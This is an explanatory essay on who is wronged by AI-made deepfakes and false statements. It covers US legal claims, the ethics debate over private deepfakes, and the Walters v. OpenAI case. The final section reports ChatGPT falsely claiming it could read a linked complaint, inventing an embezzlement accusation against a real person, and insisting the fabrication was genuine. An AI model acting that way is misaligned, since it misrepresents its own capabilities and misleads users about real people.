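# Who Is Harmed When AI Deceives: The Person Depicted or the Audience Misled

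## The depicted person, the audience and the law that protects each

When an AI system produces a false statement, a cloned voice or a fake video, two parties may have a complaint. The depicted person is the real person whose name, face, voice or conduct the output represents, whether or not that person ever sees it. The audience is the people who receive the output and may form a false belief from it. Both parties had legal claims long before generative AI existed, but those claims developed separately. Defamation law and the right to control one's own likeness protect the depicted person, while fraud and consumer protection law protect the audience. Which party a court, a legislature or an AI company focuses on largely determines who can complain and what they have to prove.

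A fake advertisement from 2025 affected both the people it depicted and its audience. That summer, patients began contacting the office of David Amron, a Los Angeles surgeon who treats lipedema, about a video in which he seemed to endorse a "miracle" cream. Lipedema, a painful, chronic build-up of fat in the legs, has no cure. Amron (2026) told the US Senate's Special Committee on Aging that scammers had combined real footage from his YouTube channel with an AI-generated face and voice of his colleague, the physician Karen Herbst, and added AI images of celebrities and stolen media logos. His staff reported every version they found to Meta, the domain registrars and the search engines, but for eleven days a new version appeared whenever one came down.

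One buyer, Beth Holland, was Amron's patient. She paid $300 for six bottles of the cream, which did nothing for her, according to TODAY's *Woman Speaks Out After Being Scammed by Ad With Deepfake of* (2025).

Holland clearly has a complaint, as do the other buyers, who included several more of Amron's patients. Viewers who ordered nothing but came away believing that a cream can treat lipedema have a weaker one. The people depicted in the video also have a complaint: Amron, Herbst, and Oprah Winfrey, Kelly Clarkson and Carnie Wilson, whose testimonials the scammers faked. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures and misuse, lists Holland and everyone depicted except Herbst as harmed in its entry for the case, *Incident 1341*. An automatic classifier filed the entry under "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", which describes Holland's complaint better than Amron's.

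### Harms, wrongs and four combinations

A harm leaves someone worse off. A wrong violates a claim that someone holds, and it can occur without harm. Holland's credit card company eventually refunded her $300, leaving her with almost no financial harm, but the seller had still lied to her to get her money. Harm can also occur without a wrong, since an accurate news report about a surgeon's malpractice record may drive patients away without wronging the surgeon.

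For depicted people the gap between harm and wrong can be wide. The British fact-checking charity behind Full Fact's *how academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) found eight videos in which Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, appeared to discuss the menopause. Selbie does not use social media and had not seen them until Full Fact got in touch. If the videos wronged him, they did so before he knew of them and perhaps before they cost him anything. (Whether a fake that nobody else ever sees can wrong its subject is a question on which philosophers disagree.)

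Depicted people also disagree about what the wrong is. Amron told the senators that he was disturbed most by the scammers using his name to deceive his own patients, more than by the misuse of his image. Maurice Sholas, a New Orleans doctor who treats disabled children, found his face on TikTok selling vitamins. In *Deepfake Doctors*, an episode of an AARP podcast on scams, he described twenty years of work "taken without my permission". A friend's husband had bought a bottle, but Sholas's complaint would stand even if nobody had, whereas Amron's depends on the audience being deceived.

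Since an output can affect either party without the other, there are four combinations:

- Both: the lipedema advertisement, which used Amron's likeness and took Holland's money.
- Only the depicted person: a sexual image of a real woman that everyone who receives it knows to be AI-made.
- Only the audience: a white-coated "doctor" who does not exist, giving false health advice on YouTube.
- Neither: a clearly labelled parody in which a politician's cloned voice sings a nursery rhyme.

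AI videos of invented doctors are common. Chen's *Doctors Impersonated, Patients Misled* describes an analysis by the Taiwan FactCheck Center and a government cybersecurity institute of 74 YouTube channels that regularly published such videos, most of them built to nearly identical templates. One claim in circulation was that green bananas can treat frequent night-time urination. A viewer who believes this has a grievance that no real doctor shares, because the doctor in the video is invented.

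An output can also move from one combination to another when people share it. If someone crops the label off the parody and reposts it with a less innocent song, the politician and the new viewers may both have a complaint, even though the voice clone is the same. The combination depends on what a particular audience received and in what context. US defamation law accounts for this through the reasonable-reader test, under which courts consider whether an ordinary reader in that context would take a statement as fact.

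### Five legal claims

As of July 2026 the United States had no national law on deepfake scams. Ferraro (2026), a lawyer who testified at the same Senate hearing as Amron, said that regulators had relied on existing laws instead, and private claimants mostly have to do the same. The table sets out the five most important claims in their usual American form, though details vary by state. The elements of defamation follow Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* (2026), a law firm's memorandum, and the test for consumer deception is the one the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, adopted in 1983.

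| Claim | Elements | Who sues | Must anyone have been misled? | Loss to show | What the court can order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A false statement of fact about the claimant, communicated to a third party, with fault, that damages reputation | The depicted person | Someone must receive the statement, and a reasonable reader must be able to take it as fact; proof that a given recipient believed it is not essential | Damage to reputation, which courts presume in some cases | Damages, sometimes punitive; orders against repeating the statement are rare |
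| Fraud and negligent misrepresentation | Fraud: a knowing or reckless falsehood on a material point, meant to induce reliance, then justified reliance and loss. Negligent misrepresentation: carelessness takes the place of knowledge, usually in a business setting | The member of the audience who relied on it | Yes, the claimant | Financial loss caused by the reliance | Damages; cancellation of the sale; punitive damages for fraud |
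| Consumer deception | A material claim or omission likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably | The FTC; under state laws, attorneys general and often consumers | No, a likelihood is enough | None for the FTC; consumers usually must show some loss | An order to stop; refunds or civil penalties where a statute allows them |
| Right of publicity | Use of a person's name, face or voice without consent, usually for commercial gain | The depicted person, or in some states the heirs | No | Often the market value of the use; some statutes set a minimum sum | An order to stop; damages; the defendant's profits |
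| False endorsement | Commercial use of a person's identity that is likely to confuse the audience about that person's approval | A depicted person with a commercial interest in that identity | Confusion must be likely; actual confusion is strong evidence | Injury to that commercial interest, actual or likely | An order to stop; damages; the defendant's profits |

In the defamation row, the fault a plaintiff must show depends on who is suing. A private person generally has to show negligence, while a public figure must show actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Publication is easier to show. Quinn Emanuel's lawyers write that delivering the output to a single user may be enough if a court treats the AI company as the speaker.

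In the cream advertisement case, almost every row of the table has a claimant. Holland could sue the seller for fraud, since the seller knew that Amron had endorsed nothing and wanted viewers to think he had, but her refund would leave her little to recover. Amron could sue for defamation, arguing that a video of a lipedema surgeon recommending a useless cream is a false statement about his professional conduct. He could also bring a right-of-publicity claim without showing what viewers thought, but a false endorsement claim would depend on what they were likely to think.

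The FTC could challenge the advertisement without considering the faces in it. The advertisement also cited tests on more than 11,532 women, 96% of whom supposedly noticed an improvement. If those figures were invented, they would mislead buyers whoever presented them. The agency has a more specific rule, in force since April 2024, against impersonating businesses and government bodies. It has proposed extending the rule to cover impersonating individuals, but in July 2026 Ferraro still described the extension as a proposal.

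British law makes a similar distinction between the person depicted and the audience. One fake video of David Taylor-Robinson, a professor of children's public health whom scammers presented as a menopause expert, drew more than 365,000 views before TikTok banned the account. The law firm CMS identifies privacy, defamation and passing off (roughly the British counterpart of false endorsement) as the rights at stake for people in his position. It treats the effect on buyers as a matter for consumer-protection and advertising regulators.

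Abbas, Chesterman and Putra (2026), in *Beyond Falsehoods 2026*, coded 409 laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information from around the world, and counted 11 new ones in 2016 and 71 in 2025. Earlier measures relied on broad bans on "false information", which at least nominally protect the audience. Newer ones more often target specific harms, including deepfakes and non-consensual intimate imagery, and since 2023 more of them have given remedies to victims. This looks like a partial shift towards protecting the depicted person, though broad bans and criminal penalties remain among the most common approaches.

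### False belief as the injury and as the route

Holland told TODAY that she ordered the cream because "I thought it was affiliated with Dr. Amron." That belief would matter differently in two possible lawsuits. In her own fraud claim, it is the injury, or at least the beginning of it, because the seller misled her and she lost money by acting on the lie. In a false-endorsement claim brought by Amron, her belief is how the advertisement harmed him. She would be a useful witness to the confusion but would not share in the damages.

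Defamation works the same way. A lie damages a person's reputation by changing what others think of them, so the claim requires an audience, but it doesn't cover the audience's own losses. A reader who cancels an appointment with an excellent surgeon because of a false story may get worse treatment as a result, but has no claim under defamation law.

The Supreme Court spelled out this division in 2014, in a false-advertising dispute between the printer maker Lexmark and Static Control, a supplier of parts for refilled toner cartridges. The case fell under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute that also contains the false-endorsement claim. A claimant must show "an injury to a commercial interest in sales or business reputation" (ruling quoted in Tushnet, 2014, *Lexmark International, Inc. v. Static Control Components, Inc*). Justice Scalia granted that commercial injuries from false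 advertising are in a sense "derivative" of the injuries to deceived consumers. Yet a consumer "hoodwinked into purchasing a disappointing product" cannot sue under the Act, as Truth in Advertising's *Lanham Act Gets Makeover* reports.

Changing the facts helps sort the five claims. Suppose a large label had marked the cream video as fake, and every viewer had read and understood it. Holland would have no fraud claim, and the FTC would have no deceptive endorsement to pursue. Amron's defamation and false-endorsement claims would probably fail too, since nobody would take the endorsement as real. His right-of-publicity claim would survive, because the seller would still be using his face to sell cream without his consent. Now suppose there was no label and the seller had used an invented doctor instead of Amron. Holland and the FTC would keep their claims, but Amron would have none.

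Scammers tried something close to that second change with Sholas's face. When he complained to the account using it, its operators left the video up but altered the image, adding age lines and making some of his teeth look different or missing. He thought they did this so they could deny that the man was him. Each alteration weakened his claim as the person depicted but did not protect viewers who might buy the vitamins.

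Some losses fall outside all five claims. An orthopaedic surgeon in Taipei whom scammers have repeatedly impersonated told Chen that the videos' worst effect is eroding patients' trust in doctors. That loss of trust also affects doctors who have never appeared in a fake video and patients who have never watched one. None of them could easily point to a false statement about themselves or a purchase they regret. A regulator's order against the seller is probably the closest thing to a remedy.

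### Standing, statutory damages and Section 230

A claimant who fits a row of the table may still lack standing, the legal entitlement to bring a claim. In US federal courts, standing requires a concrete injury of the claimant's own. The Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how this rule affects depicted people who have no audience. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had marked 8,185 people as a "potential match" for names on a Treasury Department list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers, but had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to outside businesses. Jones Day's *Supreme Court Narrows Article III Standing in Damages Actions* (2021) explains that the other 6,332 had no standing on the main claim because the injury they alleged resembled defamation, which requires publication. Circulating the label inside the company did not count as publication. According to the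 American Law Institute's *US Supreme Court Cites Torts Restatement*, Justice Thomas dissented and would have let all of them sue.

Congress had given all 8,185 people a legal right to reasonable care over their files. Under the majority's reasoning, however, people whose right is violated can sue in federal court only if the violation also harmed them. State courts set their own rules on standing, and some are less strict.

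Statutory damages are a sum set by statute that claimants can recover without proving the size of their loss. They suit depicted people, whose injuries are often real but hard to value in money. California's right-of-publicity statute sets a minimum of $750. The jury in the TransUnion case awarded each class member almost $1,000 in statutory damages and more than $6,000 in punitive damages, according to the law firm Wiley's article *U.S. Supreme Court Clarifies Circuit Split* (2021). After the Supreme Court's ruling, most of the class could not collect that money. Claimants seeking statutory damages in federal court must still show a concrete injury, even though they need not prove its size.

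Finding a defendant can be harder than either. Neither Amron's staff nor TODAY's reporters could reach anyone behind the cream, so the obvious target is the platform that carried the advertisement. Section 230, a US law of 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that others supply. The shield does not cover intellectual-property claims, and courts disagree about whether a state right of publicity counts as one. This exception may therefore sometimes let a depicted person sue the platform, but it does not help a defrauded buyer. Quinn Emanuel notes that it is unsettled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own AI model wrote the false statement, since such output is arguably the company's own speech.

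## A fake nobody else sees: the ethical dispute over who is wronged

In the TransUnion case, the Supreme Court denied standing on the main claim to people whose mislabelled files no outside business had seen. In 2020, the ethicist Carl Öhman described a purer example of a falsehood without an audience, a sexual deepfake that only its maker can ever see, and philosophers have been arguing about it since.

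In Öhman's example, person A posts a video of themselves on a public site. Person B, knowing that A would disapprove, feeds the footage to a deep-learning program that realistically puts A's face onto an actor in a pornographic video. The technology guarantees that A can never find out about the video and prevents B from sharing it with anyone. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, adds the condition that nobody else can learn that the video exists.

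These conditions rule out most ordinary complaints. A suffers no distress and no damage to reputation, work or relationships. The video deceives nobody, since only B, who made it, sees it, and B got the footage without stealing or hacking anything. Öhman still believed that most people would think B was doing something wrong, although he had no data to show it.

He presented the example as a puzzle about consistency. Most people think it is wrong to make a pornographic deepfake of someone without their consent. Most also think that an ordinary sexual fantasy about someone is permissible, even though the person has not consented to that either. Under the two conditions, the moral difference is hard to identify, since both the video and the fantasy are images that one person assembles from what another has made public. Effort doesn't seem to explain it, because an elaborate fantasy would still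 be permissible and a deepfake that took one click would still seem wrong.

Öhman's solution was to consider the wider practice as well as B's video. Taken alone, he argued, the video is no worse than a fantasy. But deepfake pornography is mostly made by men and depicts women, and the practice helps reduce women to sexual objects even if no single video does. This would explain why a private sexual deepfake of Jennifer Lawrence seems worse than one of George W. Bush. It also means that A has no personal complaint, because the injury is to women as a group. Kirkpatrick agrees that this explains much of what is bad about real deepfake pornography, but points out that B would also seem to wrong a rich, white, heterosexual man by making such a video of him. If so, gender oppression cannot be the whole explanation.

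### Accounts centred on the depicted person

Several philosophers have looked for a wrong that B does to A in particular. They disagree about whether B must show the video to someone to wrong A.

de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues for a right to digital self-representation. Others may not use digital data of a person's face or voice to make hyper-realistic footage that portrays them in ways they would object to. Read literally, this covers A. But de Ruiter gives two reasons for the right, and only one of them clearly applies to a video that nobody sees.

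That reason is Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. B uses A's face for B's own gratification, against A's known wishes. The other reason is that people know one another by face and voice, so a realistic fake interferes with how a person's identity takes shape among other people. De Ruiter supports this second reason with interviews with women who had discovered sexual deepfakes of themselves, one of whom described desperately wanting to say "That's not me!" When nobody else sees the fake, A has nobody to say this to, so only the Kantian reason is left to explain the wrong. De Ruiter thinks that reason cannot explain what is distinctive about deepfakes.

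Daniel Story and Ryan Jenkins (2023) accept that their account does not cover the private case. They argue that people have a right not to have others tamper with their social identity, based on their interest in managing their own relationships. Someone who posts a sexual deepfake of another person online without consent violates that right, and the violation is more serious when the fake is harder to doubt. But B posts nothing and does not plan to change how anyone sees A. As Kirkpatrick reports, Story and Jenkins conclude that it is "not obvious" that someone like B does anything inherently wrong. They still find the practice worrying, partly because secure files are rare and deepfake apps probably include a share button.

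*Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen 2022) describes an injury that requires publicity but not belief. It begins with a legend, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson tells an aide to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. Nobody will believe the rumour, but the opponent will have to deny it. Rini and Cohen imagine the same trick with a deepfake. Even if everyone accepts the politician's denial, the people behind the video have forced him to stand at a podium and make it. Rini and Cohen define illocutionary harm ("illocutionary wronging" in the abstract) as illegitimately forcing someone to perform a speech act, such as a denial, that they would rather avoid.

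The words in the fake may even be true. In 2001 a tabloid published photographs of the actress Portia de Rossi with her girlfriend, and for several years de Rossi avoided discussing the subject with reporters. Rini and Cohen argue that if someone had released a deepfake of her announcing that she was a lesbian, she would have had to confirm or deny it publicly.

Nobody can force A to deny a video that A will never hear about. Another of Rini and Cohen's charges, virtual domination, comes closer to the private case. They describe men on Reddit ordering custom videos of particular actresses as casually as they would order pizza toppings, and argue that this turns real women into digital toys with no will of their own. B arguably does the same to A in private. But someone who doubts that B's video wrongs A will also doubt that B dominates A by playing with A's image if doing so doesn't affect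 how anyone treats A.

In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn (2025) explains the wrong by looking at how the image is made, without reference to an audience. If someone hides a camera in an Airbnb and films two guests having sex, the guests have consented to the sex but not to the filming. Making a sexual image of someone requires separate consent. Benn argues that this requirement also applies to deepfakes, because it depends on two connections between people and their photographs, both of which can remain after a photograph is manipulated.

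People are usually identifiable in a photograph, but resemblance alone does not make something a picture of a person. Benn borrows the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of an ant that happens to trace a recognisable caricature of Winston Churchill as it crawls on sand. The ant has never seen Churchill and has not made a picture of him. A photograph also has a material connection to the person in front of the camera, which is why a blurry picture of your feet is still a picture of you even if nobody could tell. Photographers have combined negatives and retouched portraits since the nineteenth century, and Benn finds no sharp line between a filtered photograph and a deepfake where the need for consent could end. B's video shows A's recognisable face and derives from real footage of A, so B wrongs A by making it, whether or not any harm follows.

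The step from the hidden camera to the deepfake is questionable because the camera intrudes on a private moment and B's program does not. Someone who thinks the filming is wrong because it intrudes can accept everything Benn says about photographs and still find nothing wrong with B's video. Benn replies that privacy is itself a matter of consent, since people often give it up willingly and it is violated only when they have not agreed to the loss. This shows why consent matters when there is an intrusion, but not that B needs A's consent when there is no intrusion.

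The material connection may also give too many people grounds to object. Benn thinks using a single pixel of someone's photograph to set a skin tone probably would not require consent. But if the connection always holds, Benn writes, anyone whose pictures helped train an image generator could object whenever someone uses it to make pornography.

### A wrong without harm, and a stalemate

Kirkpatrick tries to explain why A's consent should matter. A trespasser who crosses your land and damages nothing still seems to wrong you, because it was up to you who could enter. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick argues that people have an interest in this authority for its own sake. Kirkpatrick extends the argument to faces and voices, and calls the resulting protection a right against "algorithmic conscription", meaning the use of someone's biometric features as raw material for performances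 they never gave.

Two examples support the idea. In one, A owes B £50 and intends to pay, but B steals A's chequebook, forges a cheque for exactly £50 and cashes it. B gets only what A owed, but still wrongs A by making a decision that belonged to A. In the other, someone uses a body double and a pornographic actor's face to make a frame-by-frame deepfake of a scene the actor really did perform. The original is already public, so the copy reveals nothing new and gives no false impression of what the actor has done. Kirkpatrick thinks its maker wrongs the actor anyway. That is hard to explain on Story and Jenkins's account, because the video doesn't misrepresent the actor's social identity.

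The cheque example is an imperfect parallel to a video nobody else sees. B steals a chequebook, which is a wrong in itself, while in Öhman's example B uses footage that A had made public. The forged cheque also goes to a bank that acts on it. Kirkpatrick adds that B would have wronged A even if B had died before cashing the cheque. That version is closer to the video, but B has still stolen the chequebook.

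Authority over one's image could easily become too broad. It would be absurd to need permission to show a hairdresser a photograph of a stranger's haircut, paint a celebrity from a press photo, draw a rude caricature of a politician or have a fantasy prompted by a yearbook picture. Kirkpatrick allows all four. The hairdresser's customer, the painter and the cartoonist are depicting someone, and any new picture they produce is their own interpretation, whereas a deepfake program simulates the person by processing their features. Kirkpatrick thinks a fantasy, which stays in the mind, does not use anyone's image at all, whereas a deepfake is an object in the world.

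This gives Kirkpatrick an answer to Öhman's puzzle about fantasy, but the distinction between depicting and simulating is harder to apply to skilled handwork. Suppose a retoucher cuts A's face out of a photograph and blends it by hand into a pornographic still. No algorithm has processed A's features, yet anyone who objects to B's video will probably object to this picture too. Benn's account covers it easily, because the retoucher used a real photograph of A. A realistic pornographic drawing from memory, which Öhman raised as a difficulty for his own view, is harder for both Kirkpatrick and Benn.

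Kirkpatrick admits that these arguments may not persuade someone who sees B's video as a fantasy produced by other means. Almost everyone agrees that it is gravely wrong to rape an unconscious person, even if the victim never finds out and suffers no injury or trauma. There is no such agreement about private deepfakes, and Kirkpatrick concedes "a genuine intuition stalemate" about them. The paper therefore aims only to explain what is at stake for people who already think that B acts wrongly.

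The stalemate is only about making a fake and keeping it private. Once B posts the video, de Ruiter, Story and Jenkins, and Rini and Cohen can all explain why A has a complaint, and labeling the video "fake" would not necessarily remove that complaint. Any of their accounts could justify a law against sharing sexual deepfakes. A ban on making them for private use needs an account like Benn's or Kirkpatrick's, or an appeal to the risk that private files leak.

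### Accounts centred on the audience

Concerns about deception do not apply to B's video. De Ruiter points out that "deceive" is a success verb, like "win", so nobody has deceived anyone until somebody accepts something false as true. A husband who used the technique to put his wife on a famous late-night show did not deceive her, because she knew she had never been on it. B likewise knows that A never made a pornographic film.

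When a fake deceives its viewer, the Kantian objection is that it undermines the viewer's autonomy. De Ruiter states this only briefly, but it fits the lipedema advertisement well. Beth Holland wanted a cream that her surgeon recommended, and no such cream existed. The seller got her to act on a choice she did not really have. On this view, the seller wronged her when she made the purchase, and the later refund did not change that.

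Other accounts concern recordings in general. Don Fallis argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. A video is good evidence of an event if it is much more likely to exist when the event happened than when it did not. Suppose, for illustration, that a real bribe has a one in two chance of being caught on video, and that there is a one in a thousand chance of a convincing video existing when there was no bribe. The video is then 500 times more likely to exist if the bribe took place. If better tools raise the chance of a fake to one in ten, it is only five times more likely. Sensible viewers will then trust every such video less, including the genuine ones. As Kirkpatrick summarises the argument, deepfakes add false beliefs and also take away true ones, by making people doubt recordings they should have believed.

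Regina Rini's 2020 paper focused on how recordings keep speakers honest. Politicians who might be on somebody's phone camera, she argued, have "good reason to be as sincere and competent as possible". Recordings can also settle disputes when someone lies about what happened. If any recording might be fake, liars can dismiss the real ones. The harmed audience then includes people who have never watched a deepfake, while the person shown in a genuine recording may benefit.

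Critics think these fears go too far. Keith Harris argues that a video's power to persuade has always depended on its source as well as its content, so people who choose their sources carefully can avoid much of the danger. Joshua Habgood-Coote argues that social norms about making and sharing recordings have always supported our trust in them, and that manipulated photographs have a long history. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* similarly argues that people had reason to be critical of pictures and written reports before photography existed, and can be critical again.

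These replies are convincing against predictions of a general collapse of knowledge, but they are less reassuring for a person who receives a single well-aimed fake. Roberts (2023) notes in *How to do things with deepfakes* that Harris also argues a fake can leave viewers with a worse attitude towards its subject even when they know it is not real. A clear warning may therefore protect viewers from a false belief without fully protecting the person depicted.

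Roberts's own argument is about "open" deepfakes, which address the viewer with a request, order, invitation or promise. He calls a deepfake "closed" if the people in it talk only to one another, like a fake video of two politicians plotting. In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, a crude open deepfake appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling his troops to lay down their arms. An order is neither true nor false, so the main danger of such a video is what soldiers might do after watching it. Roberts therefore argues that open deepfakes are morally bad mainly because of the behaviour they cause.

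He shows that this kind of deception doesn't require a fake. If a restaurant manager sent a worker a video asking them to cover the early shift, the worker could forward it to a colleague, who would then turn up instead. The manager really did say every word, but the colleague is mistaken about whom the manager was addressing. With voice cloning, the deceiver doesn't need to find a suitable recording, because they can choose the speaker, the name and the request.

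Harris's advice to rely on trusted sources works poorly when a cloned voice sounds like the recipient's daughter, because the scammer is imitating a trusted source. The recipient could call the daughter back, but Roberts points out that a fake message can also ask its recipient to keep it secret or delete it, which discourages checking.

Flattery and Miller (2024), in *Deepfakes and Dishonesty*, ask which of the people involved are dishonest, rather than what a fake does to its audience. By their definition, a person acts dishonestly when they intentionally distort the facts as they see them in a context they understand to be factual. A novelist who invents a conversation for a historical novel is therefore not dishonest, because readers do not expect every detail to be true.

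In Flattery and Miller's main example, Chuck takes a pornographic film of Amy and Bob, who both consented to it, and replaces Amy's face with that of Dana, a public figure. He watches the result and uploads it to a forum, partly hoping that people will think it is real. Ed sees it there and posts a link on social media. Flattery and Miller conclude that people who produce and distribute fakes of this kind act dishonestly. Their definition also implies that Ed's beliefs matter. If he thought the video was real and shared it as real, he helped mislead his followers without distorting the facts as he saw them.

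Chuck would be dishonest even if nobody fell for the video, so dishonesty does not require a deceived audience. Whether an act is dishonest also does not settle whether it is wrong. Flattery and Miller give the example of families who hid Jews from the Nazis and lied to the Gestapo, which was dishonest but not wrong. B keeps the video private and tells nobody anything, so B is not being dishonest but may still be doing something wrong.

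### A consenting clone and a deceived grandmother

The reverse of Öhman's example is a fake that its subject has approved and that deceives someone else. Suppose Leo lets his friend Sam clone his voice, knowing that Sam will use the clone to phone Leo's grandmother, Ruth. Sam asks her in Leo's voice for $2,000 to cover a made-up emergency. Ruth recognises her grandson's voice and sends the money.

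Kirkpatrick holds that the maker of a deepfake does not wrong a person who consented to it, even if the fake later harms that person. On this view Sam has not wronged Leo, and Benn's reasoning leads to the same result. Neither has to conclude that the call was acceptable. Kirkpatrick allows for other kinds of wrong, and Benn notes that consent may not make pornography permissible if making it harms people who are not in it. But their accounts of what Sam would have owed Leo don't explain why Sam wrongs Ruth.

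De Ruiter's account covers more of the case because it includes the audience as well. Its criteria are whether the depicted person would object, whether the deepfake deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. Leo does not object, but the clone deceives Ruth, and Sam intends to take her money.

The table shows what each account implies about Leo and Ruth. The verdicts are inferences, since none of these philosophers discusses the two examples.

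| Account | Öhman's private video | The consenting clone |
|---|---|---|
| de Ruiter | Wrongs A, at least for the Kantian reason | Wrong because it deceives Ruth and Sam has a bad motive; Leo has no complaint |
| Story and Jenkins | Worrying, but perhaps not inherently wrong | Leo has no complaint; Ruth's falls outside the account |
| Rini and Cohen | No illocutionary harm; possibly virtual domination | Sam forces nothing from Leo; Ruth's complaint falls outside the account |
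| Benn | Wrongs A, who did not consent | Leo has no complaint; other people may |
| Kirkpatrick | Wrongs A without harming A | Leo has no complaint; Ruth's needs a separate explanation |
| Fallis | No effect on what recordings tell people | Gives Ruth a false belief and makes familiar voices weaker evidence |
| Rini on recordings | No effect on public testimony | Little effect, unless such calls become common |
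| Roberts | Addresses nobody and moves nobody to act | Wrongs Ruth, whom a fake request moves to pay |
| Flattery and Miller | Not dishonest, though possibly wrong | Sam is dishonest |

The $2,000 makes the comparison slightly unfair, because Öhman removed all harm from his example. Suppose instead that the clone only wishes Ruth a happy birthday and chats with her about the garden. She enjoys the call and never learns that the caller was not Leo.

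It is now much harder to say what is wrong. Roberts has little to object to, because the call leads Ruth to do nothing more harmful to her than talk, and her false belief is a small one. The Kantian objection still applies, because Sam has drawn her into a conversation she might not have wanted if she had known who, or what, she was talking to. The interest in managing one's own relationships that Story and Jenkins describe might also support an objection, if it applied to Ruth as well as to Leo. Some people will think the call wrongs her, and others will see a harmless kindness. The stalemate over B's video therefore also arises for the audience, and those who dismiss A's complaint because A is no worse off should be ready to dismiss Ruth's for the same reason.

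### Two complaints and what connects them

The simplest conclusion is that a fake can wrong two people for two unrelated reasons. This needs no special theory, just as none is needed to explain why a burglar who robs two houses has two victims. The examples support treating the complaints separately, because each person can waive only their own. Leo's consent doesn't remove Ruth's complaint. A label would have warned Ruth, but it wouldn't resolve A's complaint. Kirkpatrick compares labelling a deepfake to admitting that a signature is forged, which does not make the forgery permissible.

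Sometimes, however, one person's complaint is partly about what happened to the other. For example, part of what the scammers did to Amron was deceive his patients.

Suppose instead that Leo had agreed to the clone only so that Sam could finish recording an audiobook, and Sam then used it to call Ruth. On Kirkpatrick's account, Leo now has a complaint, since Sam has gone beyond what he permitted. But Leo would surely mind this more than an unauthorised second audiobook, because Sam has used him to trick his grandmother. Listing misuse of a voice and deception as separate wrongs leaves out that connection. The duration of the permission matters as well as its scope. Tech Policy Press' *Deepfakes and Beyond* raises the question of how people can maintain or withdraw their consent once a digital duplicate of them exists.

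The depicted person and the audience can also be the same person. Rini and Cohen describe an experiment in which researchers showed people doctored footage of themselves apparently cheating at a gambling game. Participants were willing to confess in writing to something they had not done, and many suggested reasons they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen worry about what they call panoptic gaslighting, in which someone could alter many recordings of a person's life until the victim no longer trusted their own memory. The false evidence is so hard to reject because it shows the victim's own face.

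Kant's principle may explain both wrongs. B uses A's face, and Sam uses Ruth's trust, for purposes that neither A nor Ruth has agreed to. In Kirkpatrick's terms, B and Sam have each taken over a decision that was someone else's to make. The two wrongs probably do share this, but the burglar does much the same with other people's property. The principle also gives little guidance about whose complaint should count for more. A two-victim view is therefore more than a list, since it can explain complaints like Amron's, but it is not yet a single theory of why deepfakes are wrong.

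People who are neither depicted in a deepfake nor misled by it can also have a complaint. De Ruiter gives the example of an extremist politician whose campaign team secretly commissions a fake recording of him making inflammatory remarks about a minority. The politician has consented, and he can easily disown the recording because it is clearly recognisable as a deepfake. The team still hopes it will raise ethnic tensions and win votes, and de Ruiter considers the recording wrong because of that intention. It puts members of the minority at risk, even though they do not appear in it and need not believe it.

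## False statements about real people: Walters v. OpenAI and Starbuck v. Google

A defamation claim belongs to the person a false statement is about, but whether it succeeds depends largely on the people who read the statement. In May 2025 the American radio host Mark Walters lost a defamation suit against OpenAI, partly because the one person who read ChatGPT's false claim about him didn't believe it. In July 2026 the activist Robby Starbuck got past the first stage of a similar suit against Google, in a state where a plaintiff does not have to show that anyone believed the statement.

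### The embezzlement that ChatGPT invented

Walters hosts two nationally syndicated shows about gun rights. On 3 May 2023 the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun-rights group for which Walters was a media spokesman, sued Washington State's attorney general, Robert Ferguson, over his office's investigation of the group. Frederick Riehl, who edits the gun news site AmmoLand.com, wanted a summary of the complaint. Riehl sat on SAF's board, had been friends with Walters for more than a decade and had already seen a press release about the case. The fullest account of what happened next is OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024). It is one side's brief, but it draws mostly on the chat logs and Riehl's testimony.

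Riehl first pasted passages of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new chat, pasted in a link to the complaint and asked for a list of the accusations. ChatGPT responded that it had no internet access and could not read documents, which was true of the version he was using. Riehl entered the link again with no other text. This time ChatGPT generated an apology and a summary of the complaint, though it still could not open the document. In the summary, an unnamed treasurer and chief financial officer of SAF was accused of embezzlement. When Riehl asked again whether it could read the link, ChatGPT responded that it could and named Mark Walters as the accused officer.

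Riehl knew that something was wrong. The real defendant was Ferguson, and Walters had never been SAF's treasurer. Riehl searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and the case number in ChatGPT's output belonged to an unrelated case. He then called Alan Gottlieb, the head of SAF, who told him that the story was "completely made up, crazy, never happened." When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it replied that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint by Gottlieb against Walters. Riehl never published ChatGPT's summary, and according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), he was sure within an hour and a half that it was false.

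Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files that were not public. OpenAI argued in a footnote that no reasonable user would have read the output that way. But if a board member who had the real complaint could wonder, even briefly, whether the story was true, a stranger might well have believed it.

### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason of Gwinnett County, Georgia, ruled for OpenAI without a trial on 19 May 2025, as the ABA Journal reported. She gave three grounds, each enough on its own to end the case.

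The first was that the output was not defamatory. OpenAI had argued that Walters had to pass two tests. The objective test is the reasonable-reader test, and the subjective test is whether the people who actually received the statement took it as fact.

On the objective test, Cason relied on OpenAI's warnings. The terms of use told users that outputs might be wrong, and a line below the text box read "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." According to a commentary from the think tank AEI, she also gave weight to ChatGPT's messages telling Riehl that it could not open his link and had no information from the period when SAF filed its complaint. On the subjective test, the law professor Goldman writes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the output carried no defamatory meaning because Riehl did not believe it.

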